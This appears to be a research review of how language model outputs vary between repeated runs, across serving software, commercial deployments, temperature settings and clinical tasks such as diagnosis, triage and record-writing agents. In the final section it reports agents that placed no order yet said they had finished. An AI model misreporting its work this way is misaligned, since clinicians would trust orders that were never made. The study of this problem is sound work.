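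| Batch invariance | Prompts whose full output varied | Prompts whose label varied |
|---|---|---|
| On | 0 of 70 | 0 of 70 |
| Off | 58 of 70 | 5 of 70 |

With the same greedy decoding, the same model was repeatable only in batch-invariant mode. Everything else stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the serving software caused the variation. Most of the changes in output did not affect the label, but about one prompt in 14 received different labels in different runs. The job took 18% longer with batch invariance, much less than the worst slowdowns in other tests, but one of the two Qwen models that Suzuki tried could not run in that mode.

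### Making every stage repeatable

A model can only repeat its answer if it receives the same prompt, and in a document system, several earlier steps build that prompt. Suzuki's pipeline extracts the text, using a separate AI model to read scanned pages, and divides it into passages. It converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses the vectors and word matching to find the six passages most relevant to a requirement. Gemma then writes the assessment, and the software checks that each quotation appears in its source.

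Suzuki ran this on 337 public documents from the US Food and Drug Administration, producing 776 assessments, and recorded a digital fingerprint of the output at every stage. Suzuki then repeated the whole process with interruptions, in a different order, with up to 16 items at once, on another day and on another machine with the same model of GPU. Every fingerprint matched. The fingerprints also matched across four runs on a smaller set of documents about infusion pumps. Of the 776 written reasons, 746 were different from one another, so the system was not just repeating the same text for every assessment.

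The pipeline was repeatable under the conditions tried, but these results cover only one family of assessment model on a single GPU and do not prove that it will always be repeatable. Suzuki also changed one thing at a time to see which changes would make the outputs differ.

| Change | What differed |
|---|---|
| Batch invariance off when reading scanned pages, 16 documents at once | Text of 13 of 42 documents with scanned pages |
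| Batch invariance off when making vectors | Vectors for at least 332 of 337 documents |
| A different GPU model, with the same software and settings | Text of 10 of 43 documents with scanned pages, every document's vectors, passages found for 126 of 776 assessments, and 34 labels |
| Smaller limit on prompt tokens read per step, one assessment at a time | Nothing |
| The same smaller limit, eight assessments at a time | Output of 114 to 122 of 776 assessments, and 6 to 8 labels |

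Search software can also add variation. Many systems save time by using approximate search, which does not compare the query with every passage. Suzuki rebuilt such an index from the same data in Elasticsearch, a common search program, at its default settings, and 3 of 33 queries returned different results. The pipeline avoids this by scoring every passage belonging to the device.

Two machines with the new GPU model produced identical results 11 days apart, so the change of GPU model did not add randomness. But 30 labels differed between the old and new GPU models, even among the 650 assessments whose prompts were identical on both. Suzuki did not measure which labels were correct, so the results don't show which GPU model was more accurate.

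Batch invariance was on throughout those runs, but it did not keep the output identical when the limit on tokens per step was low. When several long prompts must share a small limit, the server splits each one differently depending on what else is waiting, which changes the order of addition again. Qin and colleagues found the same problem in vLLM with Gemma 3. Raising the limit almost to its original value restored identical output.

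## How often repeated requests return the same answer

Tests of repeated medical requests have given very different results. When Chen and colleagues asked yes/no questions about lung disease notes, the models set to a temperature of 0 gave almost the same answers in all ten runs. One of the commercial deployments Suzuki tested changed its label on 18 of 70 prompts within a day. The studies used different models, tasks and ways of counting agreement.

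### Ways of counting agreement

Suppose a model answers the same yes/no question about a clinic note ten times, with nine yeses and one no. How repeatable these answers look depends on the measure. In the table, an item is one question about one document.

| Measure | What it counts | Result for this item |
|---|---|---|
| Total agreement | Items on which every run gives the same answer | Not in agreement |
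| Majority agreement | Runs that match the item's most common answer | 90% |
| Pairwise disagreement | Pairs of runs that give different answers | 9 of 45 pairs, or 20% |

Researchers then average over all the items. Some report the share of items that ever differed, which is 100% minus total agreement.

The share of items that ever differed can only rise as researchers add runs, because an extra run can break a perfect record but cannot restore one. Pairwise disagreement has no such trend. More runs supply more pairs, which makes the estimate more precise, but each pair still has the same chance of differing. If a model gives the less common of two answers with probability q in each independent run, two runs differ with probability 2q(1 − q), while all N runs agree with probability (1 − q)^N + q^N. For q = 0.05:

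| Number of runs | Chance that the item ever differs | Chance that two given runs differ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 14% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 99% | 9.5% |

Suzuki's results follow this pattern. The deployment that changed its label on 18 prompts over five runs on the first day was GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Over ten runs on two days, the number rose to 27, even though pairwise disagreement fell from 13.7% on the first day to 11.4% on the second. A figure for total agreement is therefore hard to interpret without the number of runs.

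A few runs can also make an unstable answer look stable. Suzuki calculates that if each run has a 45% chance of giving a different answer, five runs will still all match about 5% of the time (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). Five identical runs therefore rule out only chances above 45%, with 95% confidence. Testing many prompts helps, because if none of 70 prompts changes its label, the share of prompts that would change in such a test is probably below 4.2%.

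### Early tests on general benchmarks

Atil and colleagues introduced two measures of total agreement over N runs, TARr@N for raw text and TARa@N for extracted answers. In 2024, they ran five models ten times on eight nonclinical multiple-choice tasks, with a temperature of 0 and a fixed seed.

Agreement between runs depended heavily on the task. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on 99.6% of questions about whether a set of directions leads back to the start, but on only 66.7% of accounting questions and 50% of college mathematics questions. Mixtral 8x7B, a smaller model, did so on 7% of the mathematics questions. Four of the five models produced no identical text across all ten runs for any mathematics question.

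These differences affected the scores. GPT-4o answered 88% of the mathematics questions correctly in at least one run, but only 44% correctly in every run. The models are now old, but later medical tests also show that final answers vary less than the wording around them, and that outputs are much more stable on some tasks than on others.

### Near-perfect agreement on yes/no questions

The best medical evidence for stable answers comes from Chen and colleagues. They asked 12 models ten yes/no questions about each of 100 notes, which had a median length of 1,788 words. They ran each question ten times per note, so each model answered 10,000 requests. Seven models ran at a temperature of 0, and their agreement across runs was close to 100%.

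The other five were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before the final answer. They ran at a temperature of 1.0, a setting OpenAI did not let users change on its commercial reasoning models. Their agreement ranged from 93% to 100%.

These percentages show majority agreement, a lenient measure that cannot fall below 50% for a yes/no question. An average of 93% could mean that the runs split five to five on 14 notes in 100 and agreed on the rest, or that 70 notes in 100 each had one run that differed. Total agreement would be 86% in the first case and 30% in the second. Averages near 100% are much less ambiguous. At 99.5%, for example, the runs can disagree on at most 5 notes in 100.

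The study does not isolate the effect of temperature, because no model ran at both 0 and 1.0. GPT-3.5 Turbo, at a temperature of 0, almost always repeated its answers but was right only 70.2% of the time. The two most accurate models, gpt-oss-120b (97.5%) and o1 (97.3%), ran at 1.0.

### Less agreement on open-ended tasks

In *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, Yeh, Lin and colleagues (2026) let models answer more freely. They asked four models to identify any kidney-protecting drug missing from the treatment of each of 100 fictional patients with chronic kidney disease. Each model reviewed each case three times at temperature 0. The researchers reduced every response to the classes of drug it listed as missing, so differences in wording or dose did not count.

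| Model | All three runs agreed | Pairs of runs that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 89% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 13% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60% | 28% |

The last column is calculated from the study's counts. When two runs agree and the third does not, two of the three pairs of runs differ. DeepSeek R1 was the only model to give three different answers to the same case, which it did on five cases. These figures come from only three runs, and total agreement would probably be lower over ten.

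Yeh and colleagues sent their requests through OpenRouter, a service that forwards them to various providers, and checked which provider answered each one. Except for one Gemini request, the same provider answered every request to a given model, so switching between providers does not explain the variation. But because each model had a different provider, the study cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of the provider running it.

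When a model writes a whole clinic note repeatedly, the notes rarely match character for character. In *Are LLMs reliable?*, Carandang, Araña and colleagues (2025) had each of 12 models write ten notes from each of 112 transcripts of role-played consultations, with temperature and top-p set to 0. For each model and transcript, they calculated the share of pairs of notes that were identical, then reported each model's median across transcripts.

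Claude 3.5 Haiku and Meta's two smallest Llama models scored 100%. Llama 3.1 70B scored 80%, which corresponds to nine identical notes out of ten. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini scored 0%, so for a typical transcript no two of their ten notes were the same.

The researchers nevertheless consider all 12 models stable, because each had a BERTScore above 96% for similarity of meaning between runs. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words in two texts. These scores are weak evidence that the clinical content stayed the same. The models' notes also scored between 80% and 87% against notes by human experts, so notes that differ considerably can score high. A note with one changed dose or one missing "no" would share nearly all its words with the original and could score very high.

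### Fourteen commercial deployments in October 2026

In a more recent test, Suzuki assessed the parts of an answer separately. The test covered seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each in two deployments, meaning routes to the model such as its maker's interface or a cloud platform. Suzuki sent each of 70 prompts five times a day on two consecutive days.

These were the same prompts about blood glucose meters that Suzuki used to test batch invariance. Each was between 12,000 and about 500,000 characters long and contained one requirement to check. The possible labels were "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" and "Cannot determine". Suzuki requested a temperature of 0, a seed of 0 and a fixed JSON schema wherever the deployment accepted them, and left reasoning at the provider's default.

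The table shows how many of the 70 prompts had at least one differing answer in the first day's five runs. Each cell lists the result from the maker's own interface first and the cloud platform second. The platforms are Azure for OpenAI's models, Amazon Bedrock for Anthropic's and Agent Platform for Google's.

| Model | Label | Cited passages | Full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 14 / 18 | 20 / 25 | 70 / 70 |
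| GPT-6 Astra | 6 / 10 | 11 / 15 | 70 / 70 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 13 / 14 | 42 / 42 | 70 / 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 / 10 | 23 / 28 | 70 / 70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 / 0 | 11 / 1 | 31 / 2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0 / 1 | 3 / 3 | 52 / 61 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 14 / 11 |

Eight deployments returned text that varied between runs on every prompt, but most labels stayed the same. Even GPT-6 Luna on Azure gave the same label in all five runs on 52 of 70 prompts.

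One requirement was that a study include at least two meters and at least ten measurements per glucose level on each. In five runs on the same documents, Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. It cited studies with ten meters when it answered "Satisfied", and different studies in the same document, with five meters and two measurements each, when it answered "Not satisfied".

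More often, the runs differed on whether the documents contained enough information to determine the answer. Across the fourteen deployments, the label changed in 101 cases on the first day, and in 81 of them at least one run returned "Cannot determine". The figures for OpenAI's models may be slightly too high because 39 of their responses in the main experiment reached the length limit without producing readable JSON, and Suzuki counts each as a difference in every field.

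The cited evidence varied more than the labels. Haiku 5.5, accessed through Anthropic's own interface, kept the same label on 57 prompts but cited different passages on 30 of them. Suzuki treats two quotations as the same passage if they overlap by one character, so 30 may be an undercount. Formatting explains little of the variation in quotations. Ignoring spaces, punctuation and capital letters reduced the number of prompts with differing quotations by at most six for any deployment.

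#### Differences between routes and days

The same model can behave differently depending on the route used to access it. Haiku 4.5 changed its text on 31 prompts through Anthropic's interface but on only 2 through Amazon Bedrock, with the same version and request settings. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but chance could explain the difference in labels, which changed on 4 prompts through Anthropic's interface and none through Bedrock. For the other six models, Suzuki found no difference in labels between routes, although 70 prompts are too few to detect a small one.

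A deployment can also give stable answers within a day but different ones the next. On each day, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs of every prompt, both through Google's own interface and through Agent Platform. But the second day's label differed from the first day's on one prompt through Google's interface and on two through Agent Platform, although the model name was the same. The full text of its answers changed more. On Agent Platform, the text of two runs differed at most 7% of the time within a day and 52% of the time across days.

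Haiku 4.5 on Bedrock, one of the most stable deployments in the main test, similarly became less repeatable in a follow-up with 49 shorter prompts. Its responses to each prompt were byte-identical on the first day, but pairs of runs differed 24% of the time on the second. A hospital that tested it only on the first day would have concluded that it was fully repeatable.

Suzuki's company sells a deterministic alternative to these services. The test covered only one region and two days per deployment. The requests cost an estimated $1,291, which limited the size of the test, and more runs would have revealed more unstable prompts.

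### The disappearing temperature setting

The advice to set the temperature to 0 applies only where the service allows it. Of Suzuki's fourteen deployments, only the two Haiku 4.5 deployments ran at 0. The eight deployments of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Luna, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 rejected the setting, so Suzuki had to remove it and use the provider's default. The four Google deployments accepted it, but it had no effect. According to Google's documentation, which Suzuki cites, its models ignore temperature, top-p and top-k from Gemini 3.6 Flash onward.

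Google's approach is easier to miss because the request succeeds. Researchers could report in good faith that they set the temperature to 0 when the setting had no effect. A rejected setting produces an error, although a program that removes the setting and retries without telling the user would hide it.

*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley et al., 2026) compared eight language models at removing identifying details from 100 children's cancer notes. Seven ran at a temperature of 0, but Claude Opus 4.8 did not accept the setting through Bedrock, so the comparison mixes two ways of choosing tokens. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had almost the same overall score in five trials (0.918 ± 0.001), but it could still have missed different details each time.

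Chen and colleagues' suggestion to choose a model that allows a temperature of 0 is therefore becoming harder to follow. Of the seven commercial models Suzuki tested, only Haiku 4.5 allows this. The main alternative is to run an open model on the hospital's own server, where the hospital controls the decoder.

#### What seeds and fingerprints deliver

Both of OpenAI's GPT-6 models accepted a fixed seed of 0, but repeated requests still returned different text on all 70 prompts through both routes.

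One Google deployment came closer to repeating its outputs. Gemini 3.6 Flash, through Google's own interface, sometimes reused stored calculations from an earlier request (caching). When neither of two requests on the same day used the cache, the outputs differed only 0.2% of the time. When exactly one used it, they differed 99.8% of the time, and when both did, 45% of the time. This suggests that the seed repeated the random draws as long as the server calculated in the same way, which the user cannot control. Caching does not explain all the variation, though. On Agent Platform, the same model varied on 61 of 70 prompts with caching turned off, and for OpenAI's models Suzuki found no link between caching and variation.

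Rover, Siqueira and colleagues (2026) tested seeds at a temperature of 0 in *Same Prompt, Different Answer*. They had models summarize 30 abstracts of machine-learning papers and extract details from them as JSON. They sent a seed of 42 to OpenAI and Google, but not to Anthropic, whose interface does not support one. Using a seed did not predict which models repeated their output. DeepSeek Chat returned identical JSON 80% of the time without a seed, compared with 44% for GPT-4 with one. When the researchers added a background passage to the prompt, the rate fell to 23% for GPT-4 and was 7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also had a seed.

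OpenAI's system fingerprint identifies the server configuration, so users can check it to detect a change on the server. Experiments cited by Sugihara and colleagues showed that the fingerprint does not make outputs match. Some users cannot see which model version answered. Chen and colleagues, for example, reached OpenAI's models through a hospital gateway that accepted a general name, such as "gpt-4o", and did not return the exact version.

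### Why the results differ

The length of the answer explains part of the contrast. Atil and colleagues found that longer outputs agreed less, both in the text and in the extracted answer. Chen and colleagues asked for one word, while Carandang and colleagues asked for a whole note. In a control test by Rover and colleagues, a small Llama model on a local computer reproduced JSON records every time and three-sentence summaries 93% of the time. Length is not the only factor, however, since Claude 3.5 Haiku typically wrote the same long note ten times.

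Clear questions also help make answers consistent. Chen and colleagues refined their rules until GPT-4o answered every question correctly on ten practice notes. Suzuki used sentences from official guidance unchanged, and the documents often did not clearly address them. Atil and colleagues found that, when the prompt included worked examples, models' repeated answers matched more often on tasks where the models were also more accurate. This fits the idea that borderline questions produce much of the variation. It also means that consistency on a hospital's easy cases may be a poor guide to consistency on its difficult ones.

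Prompt length has a less consistent effect. In the follow-up with 49 shorter prompts, Suzuki replaced the full documents with six relevant passages, which cut each prompt to under 9,000 characters. Nine of the fourteen deployments still varied their text on at least 48 of the 49 prompts, but labels became steadier. Pairwise disagreement on the label fell from 13.7% to 6.9% for GPT-6 Luna on Azure, and from 8.1% to 3.3% for Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's interface. Selecting passages also removed some of the conflicting evidence, so the shorter length may not be the reason. In the main test, disagreement for Opus 5.5 through the same interface was highest on the medium-length prompts (10.1%) and lowest on the longest (3.6%).

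Evidence conflicts on whether reasoning makes a model less consistent. DeepSeek R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, was the least consistent model in the kidney study. Yeh and colleagues suspect that the length of this reasoning is the cause, but they did not test this. In Chen and colleagues' study, the reasoning models also varied more than the others, but they ran at a higher temperature.

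Suzuki directly tested the effect of reasoning by reducing it to the lowest setting on the eight deployments that allowed this. The number of prompts whose label changed rose on seven of them.

| Deployment | Labels changed, default reasoning | Labels changed, lowest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI | 14 of 70 | 42 of 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure | 18 of 70 | 43 of 70 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic | 13 of 70 | 24 of 70 |
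| Claude Haiku 5.5, Bedrock | 14 of 70 | 20 of 70 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google's own interface | 0 of 70 | 7 of 70 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Agent Platform | 1 of 70 | 5 of 70 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google's own interface | 0 of 70 | 4 of 70 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Agent Platform | 0 of 70 | 0 of 70 |

GPT-6 Luna also reached the length limit without a readable answer on 53 of 1,400 requests, which accounts for some of its increase. Another possible cause is that Suzuki's prompt puts the label before the explanation, so a model without reasoning picks a label before writing anything about the evidence. Reasoning adds tokens that can vary, but it may also settle a close call before the model gives a label. A hospital that turns reasoning off to make labels more repeatable could therefore make them less repeatable.

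Newer models are not always less stable than older ones. Haiku 5.5 changed its label far more often than Haiku 4.5, but it also ran with reasoning and without a temperature of 0. Gemini 3.8 Flash varied its text on fewer prompts than the older Gemini 3.6 Flash. Neither larger nor smaller models were consistently more stable. In Carandang and colleagues' study, the smaller models from Anthropic, Meta and Mistral generally repeated their notes more exactly than the larger ones. When Chen and colleagues asked two open models to name the type of lung disease, the larger model's accuracy varied less, with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points over ten runs, compared with 2.8 for the smaller model.

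The way a company runs a model can affect reproducibility as much as the choice of model. Rover and colleagues found that models run on local computers reproduced their own output 95.6% of the time, while models behind commercial interfaces did so only 22.1% of the time. The two groups are not directly comparable, because the local models were small and, as Suzuki points out, the 22.1% is an average of only two commercial models.

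Two narrower tests support the same conclusion. Rover and colleagues also ran one Llama model both locally and through a cloud company. They attribute the lower repeatability of commercial services to those services' complex infrastructure, not to cloud hosting itself. Atil and colleagues got identical output from another copy of that model, Llama 3 8B, when they ran it on their own graphics processors without the usual speed optimizations.

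## When variation between runs changes a clinical result

Two clinic notes can differ in every sentence and still lead a doctor to do the same thing, while changing one word in a recommendation, such as "restart" to "hold", can change the treatment. Variation is more likely to affect care when a task allows many answers, a case is close to a decision boundary, the work takes several steps, or the system can act on its own answer. Lowering the temperature helps with some of these tasks, makes no clear difference to others, and stops some small models from working.

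### Emergency diagnosis at five temperatures

In *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy*, Jarrett, Hill and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o four emergency cases from a teaching curriculum, each with one correct diagnosis. They prompted it for exactly three diagnoses in JSON, with the most likely first. They ran each case 250 times at each of five temperatures from 0 to 1.0, then repeated the runs without the physical examination findings, for a total of 10,000 outputs. The table shows how often the leading diagnosis was correct at the lowest and highest temperatures.

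| Case | With examination, T = 0 | With examination, T = 1.0 | Without examination, T = 0 | Without examination, T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide poisoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Myxedema coma (severe thyroid hormone deficiency) | 100% | 98.4% | 0% | 9.2% |
| Cryptococcal meningitis (a fungal infection around the brain) | 100% | 88.8% | 100% | 82.8% |
| Ascending cholangitis (an infection of the bile ducts) | 100% | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

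With the examination findings, average accuracy fell from 100% to 89.4%, and the cholangitis case accounted for about 70% of that fall. Accuracy on that case was still 98.8% at a temperature of 0.25 and 94% at 0.5. At 1.0, a wrong diagnosis came first in three runs in ten, and cholangitis was missing from the list in one in five. A doctor who asks only once cannot tell whether the answer came from one of these runs.

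The lists also became more varied. After merging synonyms, the researchers counted an average of 4.5 different diagnoses per case across the 250 lists at a temperature of 0, and 26.25 at 1.0. For carbon monoxide poisoning the count rose from 5 to 25, although the leading diagnosis never changed. This added variety would matter little to a doctor who acts on the first diagnosis, but more to one who orders tests for all three on the list. The count includes diagnoses that appeared only once, so it exaggerates how different a typical pair of lists would be.

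Without the examination findings, average accuracy was similar at temperatures of 0 (50%) and 1.0 (48%), but the effect of temperature varied by case. Cholangitis did not appear in any of the 1,250 lists, at any temperature, because the clues that point to it, yellow skin and pain on pressing the upper right abdomen, come from the examination. Myxedema coma was second or third on all 250 lists at a temperature of 0. At 1.0 it sometimes came first, but it was missing from 17% of the lists. Greedy decoding made the wrong answer repeatable for these two patients, and the missing findings did more harm than any temperature setting.

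Four invented cases and one 2024 model cannot show how often this would happen in an emergency department. To get a wider range of ideas, Jarrett and colleagues recommend using a more structured prompt or combining several runs instead of raising the temperature.

Repeating an open-ended question can change the drug dose a model recommends, which is more than a difference in wording. In *User Beware*, a case series on drug doses for patients with kidney impairment, the same user repeated the same prompt, and the recommended daily maintenance dose varied by an average of 50% with OpenEvidence, a specialized medical system, and by 469% with ChatGPT.

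### Tasks on which temperature mattered little

Earlier studies had suggested that medical users need not worry about temperature. In 2024, researchers at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B on the records of 1,283 patients admitted through its emergency departments. The models predicted whether each patient would die in hospital and how long they would stay, and assigned a diagnosis code. Between temperatures of 0.2 and 1.0, accuracy on mortality stayed at about 90% for Llama and 80% to 83% for GPT-4. The length-of-stay predictions showed no clear trend either. The main exception was GPT-3.5, which became worse at ranking patients by their risk of death as temperature rose.

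The Mount Sinai researchers concluded that their results challenge the assumption that clinical reasoning needs a low temperature. But individual answers can change between runs while average accuracy stays the same, especially in coding, where GPT-4 got the complete code right at most 17% of the time.

The trial-abstract study by Windisch and colleagues tested GPT-4o at nine temperatures from 0 to 2.0. Up to 1.5, between 93.4% and 94.3% of the model's well-formatted participant counts fell within 1% of the true number. When the model classified 900 abstracts by whether they reported a randomized trial, the accuracy of its well-formatted answers stayed between 95.7% and 96.1% at all nine temperatures. Formatting errors did increase with temperature, mostly above 1.5.

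When an abstract states the number plainly, the right token probably has a large lead in the logits. Under the temperature formula, a lead of 8 gives odds of about 3,000:1 over a rival token at T = 1 and still 55:1 at T = 2. But the vocabulary contains many thousands of unlikely tokens, and at T = 2 their small probabilities can add up, which may explain why nonsense followed some correct answers.

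A small test in *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared open and closed questions. With sampling on, the researchers sent three clinical prompts 20 times each to two small models. The two open-ended prompts, which asked for a treatment and for the most urgent action, produced between 14 and 20 different texts. The third, which asked for a laboratory value from a note, produced one text from one model and three from the other.

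Very small changes in temperature also seem to matter little. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* compared temperatures of 0 and 0.1 on 192 short case descriptions, using eight model configurations. The diagnoses agreed in 97.5% of 1,536 pairs. Some of the remaining 2.5% might have differed even if both runs had been at 0.

### Small models that fail at temperature zero

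A temperature of 0 can make the output useless. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing privacy-preserving deployable large language models for perioperative complication detection*, had models search hospital records for 22 surgical complications and return the results as JSON. They first considered a temperature of 0 because the task calls for logical reasoning, but at that setting the smaller models often repeated the same characters over and over and could not do the task. Outputs also varied between runs with a fixed seed. They therefore set every model to a temperature of 0.6 and ran each case five times.

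Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, studied looping, a related failure, in open reasoning models working on competition mathematics. They counted a response as looping if any run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 30% of its responses, while the larger model that generated its training examples looped in 4%. The small model looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest.

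One of their explanations is that some steps are hard to learn. Suppose the training examples restate a known fact 30% of the time and take the correct next step the other 70%, but the model cannot tell the correct step from four others. It spreads the 70% over all five, at 14% each. Restating the fact is now the most likely single action, so greedy decoding chooses it, and may choose it again at the next similar point. Each repetition also makes another more likely. Sampling usually breaks the loop, but the model still has not learned the correct step, and its answers remain longer than necessary.

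These experiments used mathematics, so they may not fully explain the repeated characters in the surgical records. But they suggest that a hospital running a small model on its own computers should check for loops before choosing a temperature of 0. The makers of some reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, recommend a higher temperature to avoid loops.

### Cases near a decision boundary

Even a yes/no answer can change between runs if the case is borderline. In *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict whether a student would score above the cutoff on a depression questionnaire, given the student's other questionnaire scores. The model returned a probability, and software labelled the student positive at 0.5 or above. They ran this ten times for each of 2,258 students at a temperature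 of 0.1.

GPT-5.4 mini changed its label at least once for 532 students (23.6%) and Gemini 3 Flash for 34 (1.5%), although the two were almost equally accurate (77.4% and 77.5%). The table groups GPT-5.4 mini's results by how far a student's median probability was from the cutoff. The third row is calculated from the study's totals.

| Distance from 0.5 | Students | Label changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.05 | 47 | 47 (100%) |
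| 0.05 to under 0.10 | 129 | 118 (91%) |
| 0.10 to under 0.20 | 585 | 316 (54%) |
| 0.20 or more | 1,497 | 51 (3%) |

A shift of a few hundredths in the reported probability between runs can change the category of a student at 0.51, but not of one at 0.85. Lowering the temperature from 0.1 to 0 made no clear difference. In a sample of 400 students with five runs each, GPT-5.4 mini's label changed between runs for 15.5% of students at a temperature of 0 and 16.5% at 0.1.

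A clinic could have a person review cases near the cutoff. Reviewing everyone within 0.20 of it would catch 90% of the unstable cases but require checking a third of the students. Narrowing the band to 0.10 would reduce the work to 8% of students but catch only 31% of the unstable cases. The results could be worse in practice, because Yang and colleagues measured each student's distance from the cutoff using the median of ten runs, and a clinic that runs the model once has only one probability.

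Treatment recommendations can also change between runs when the decision is close. In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) wrote four cases in which hospital doctors reasonably disagree, and put each one to six models five times at the default settings. One patient with heart failure had a hemoglobin of 6.9, just below the usual transfusion threshold of 7. Claude 3.7 Sonnet advised against transfusing in three runs and for it in two, while Grok 3 advised for it in three and against it in two. Models also changed their recommendations between runs on whether to restart a blood thinner after a bleeding ulcer. OpenEvidence was the only one of the six that never changed a recommendation.

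When a model's advice reverses between runs, the advice a doctor reads depends on chance. Neither run is necessarily wrong, since either choice may be defensible in these cases. None of the models' answers indicated that the decision was uncertain, and a doctor who sees a consistent answer, such as OpenEvidence's, can miss the uncertainty just as easily.

Models can change their recommendations between runs even when they choose from a fixed list of options. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (Jo, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 107 real cases of liver, bile duct and pancreatic cancer that a hospital's specialists had discussed. Each model chose between surgery, chemotherapy, radiation, surveillance and further tests four times per case, through consumer websites that do not show the temperature. Later answers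 differed from the first in 12.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Pro and 30.2% for GPT-4o.

This variation also affected the study's results. Agreement with the specialists' decision ranged from 48.6% to 72.9% across models when the researchers used each model's first answer, and from 66.3% to 74.5% when they used its most common answer. The model with the highest agreement also changed. Researchers who ask each question once could therefore recommend a different model from researchers who ask it four times.

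More variation can accompany better performance. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* tested models ten times on 45 descriptions of symptoms. GPT-3.5 Turbo was wrong in all ten runs on 49% of the cases, and right in only some runs on 11%. For the newer o4-mini-high, the figures were 9% and 44%. The newer model sometimes gave the right answer on many cases that the older model always got wrong. This trade-off is not inevitable, since GPT-4.5 was either right in all ten runs or wrong in all ten on each case.

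### Work that takes several steps

In an AI agent, a language model chooses a series of actions, such as asking a question or ordering a test, and uses each result to choose the next. A small early difference between runs can therefore change the information the model has later.

Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, built an agent that questions a simulated patient, looks up test results and makes a diagnosis. They ran it five times on each of 551 cases and scored how consistent the diagnoses were. In the 49.4% of cases that scored at least 0.90, the agent was right 98.9% of the time. Errors were more common where the diagnoses differed between runs. Repeated runs can therefore help identify cases for a doctor to check, but they require five times the computation and miss errors that the agent makes in every run.

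Using a written guideline can make urgency ratings more consistent between runs. In *ALLMTS* (2026), a study of systems that judge how urgently patients need care, a model with web search gave different urgency levels between runs in 13 of 50 scenarios. The study's own system, which selects a guideline and works through it, gave the correct level in all ten runs for 47 of the 50. When the model only read the selected guideline, it was correct in all ten runs for 43.

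### Orders that change from run to run

Variation between runs is more serious when an agent can write to a patient's record. Bellibatlu and colleagues studied this with MedAgentBench, which tests agents in a simulated record system. They chose 50 tasks that could involve writing to the record: recording a measurement, making a referral, replacing magnesium or potassium, or repeating an overdue test. Two small open models, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, attempted each task five times at each of two temperatures, 0.05 and 0.7, for a total of 1,000 runs.

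The researchers' main measure of whether two orders are the same compares their full contents and the addresses to which the agent sent them. A run with no order counts as different from a run with one. The measure includes timestamps, but no two orders differed only in their timestamps. A narrower measure compares only clinical content, such as the code for a test, the recorded value, the drug and the dose. It excludes timestamps and descriptive labels, so "orthopaedic surgical referral" and "orthopedic surgery referral" count as the same order if their codes match.

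The table counts tasks, excluding those where the model placed no order in any of the five runs. A task can appear in several rows.

| | Qwen, 0.05 | Qwen, 0.7 | Llama, 0.05 | Llama, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an order in at least one run | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed in any way | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Order present in some runs, absent in others | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Orders sent to different addresses | 3 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
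| Different clinical content | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Benchmark's pass or fail changed | 0 | 0 | 8 | 21 |

At the higher temperature, pairwise disagreement rose from 8% to 29% for Qwen and from 33% to 78% for Llama. Llama's rate rose partly because it placed orders on many more tasks at that temperature. But among the 20 tasks on which it placed orders at both settings, 10 became inconsistent and none became consistent.

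Missing orders were easy to overlook. In the 26 tasks where Llama placed an order in only some runs, 72 runs contained no order, and in 61 of those the agent reported that it had finished. Not all of these were mistakes, because some tasks call for an order only if a test result is low or out of date.

A wrong address can prevent an order from being created. When the researchers sent the same referral to two addresses on the record server, the server created it at the referral address and rejected it at the general one. MedAgentBench checks only that an order is readable JSON, then reports success without sending it to the server, so the agent has no reason to try again.

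One difference in clinical content was how the runs recorded a blood pressure of 118/77. One run recorded "118/77" under the code for systolic pressure, the higher number. Another recorded 118 under the code for diastolic pressure, the lower number, and a third recorded 77 under that code. Software that plots the patient's diastolic pressure would show 118 after one run and 77 after another.

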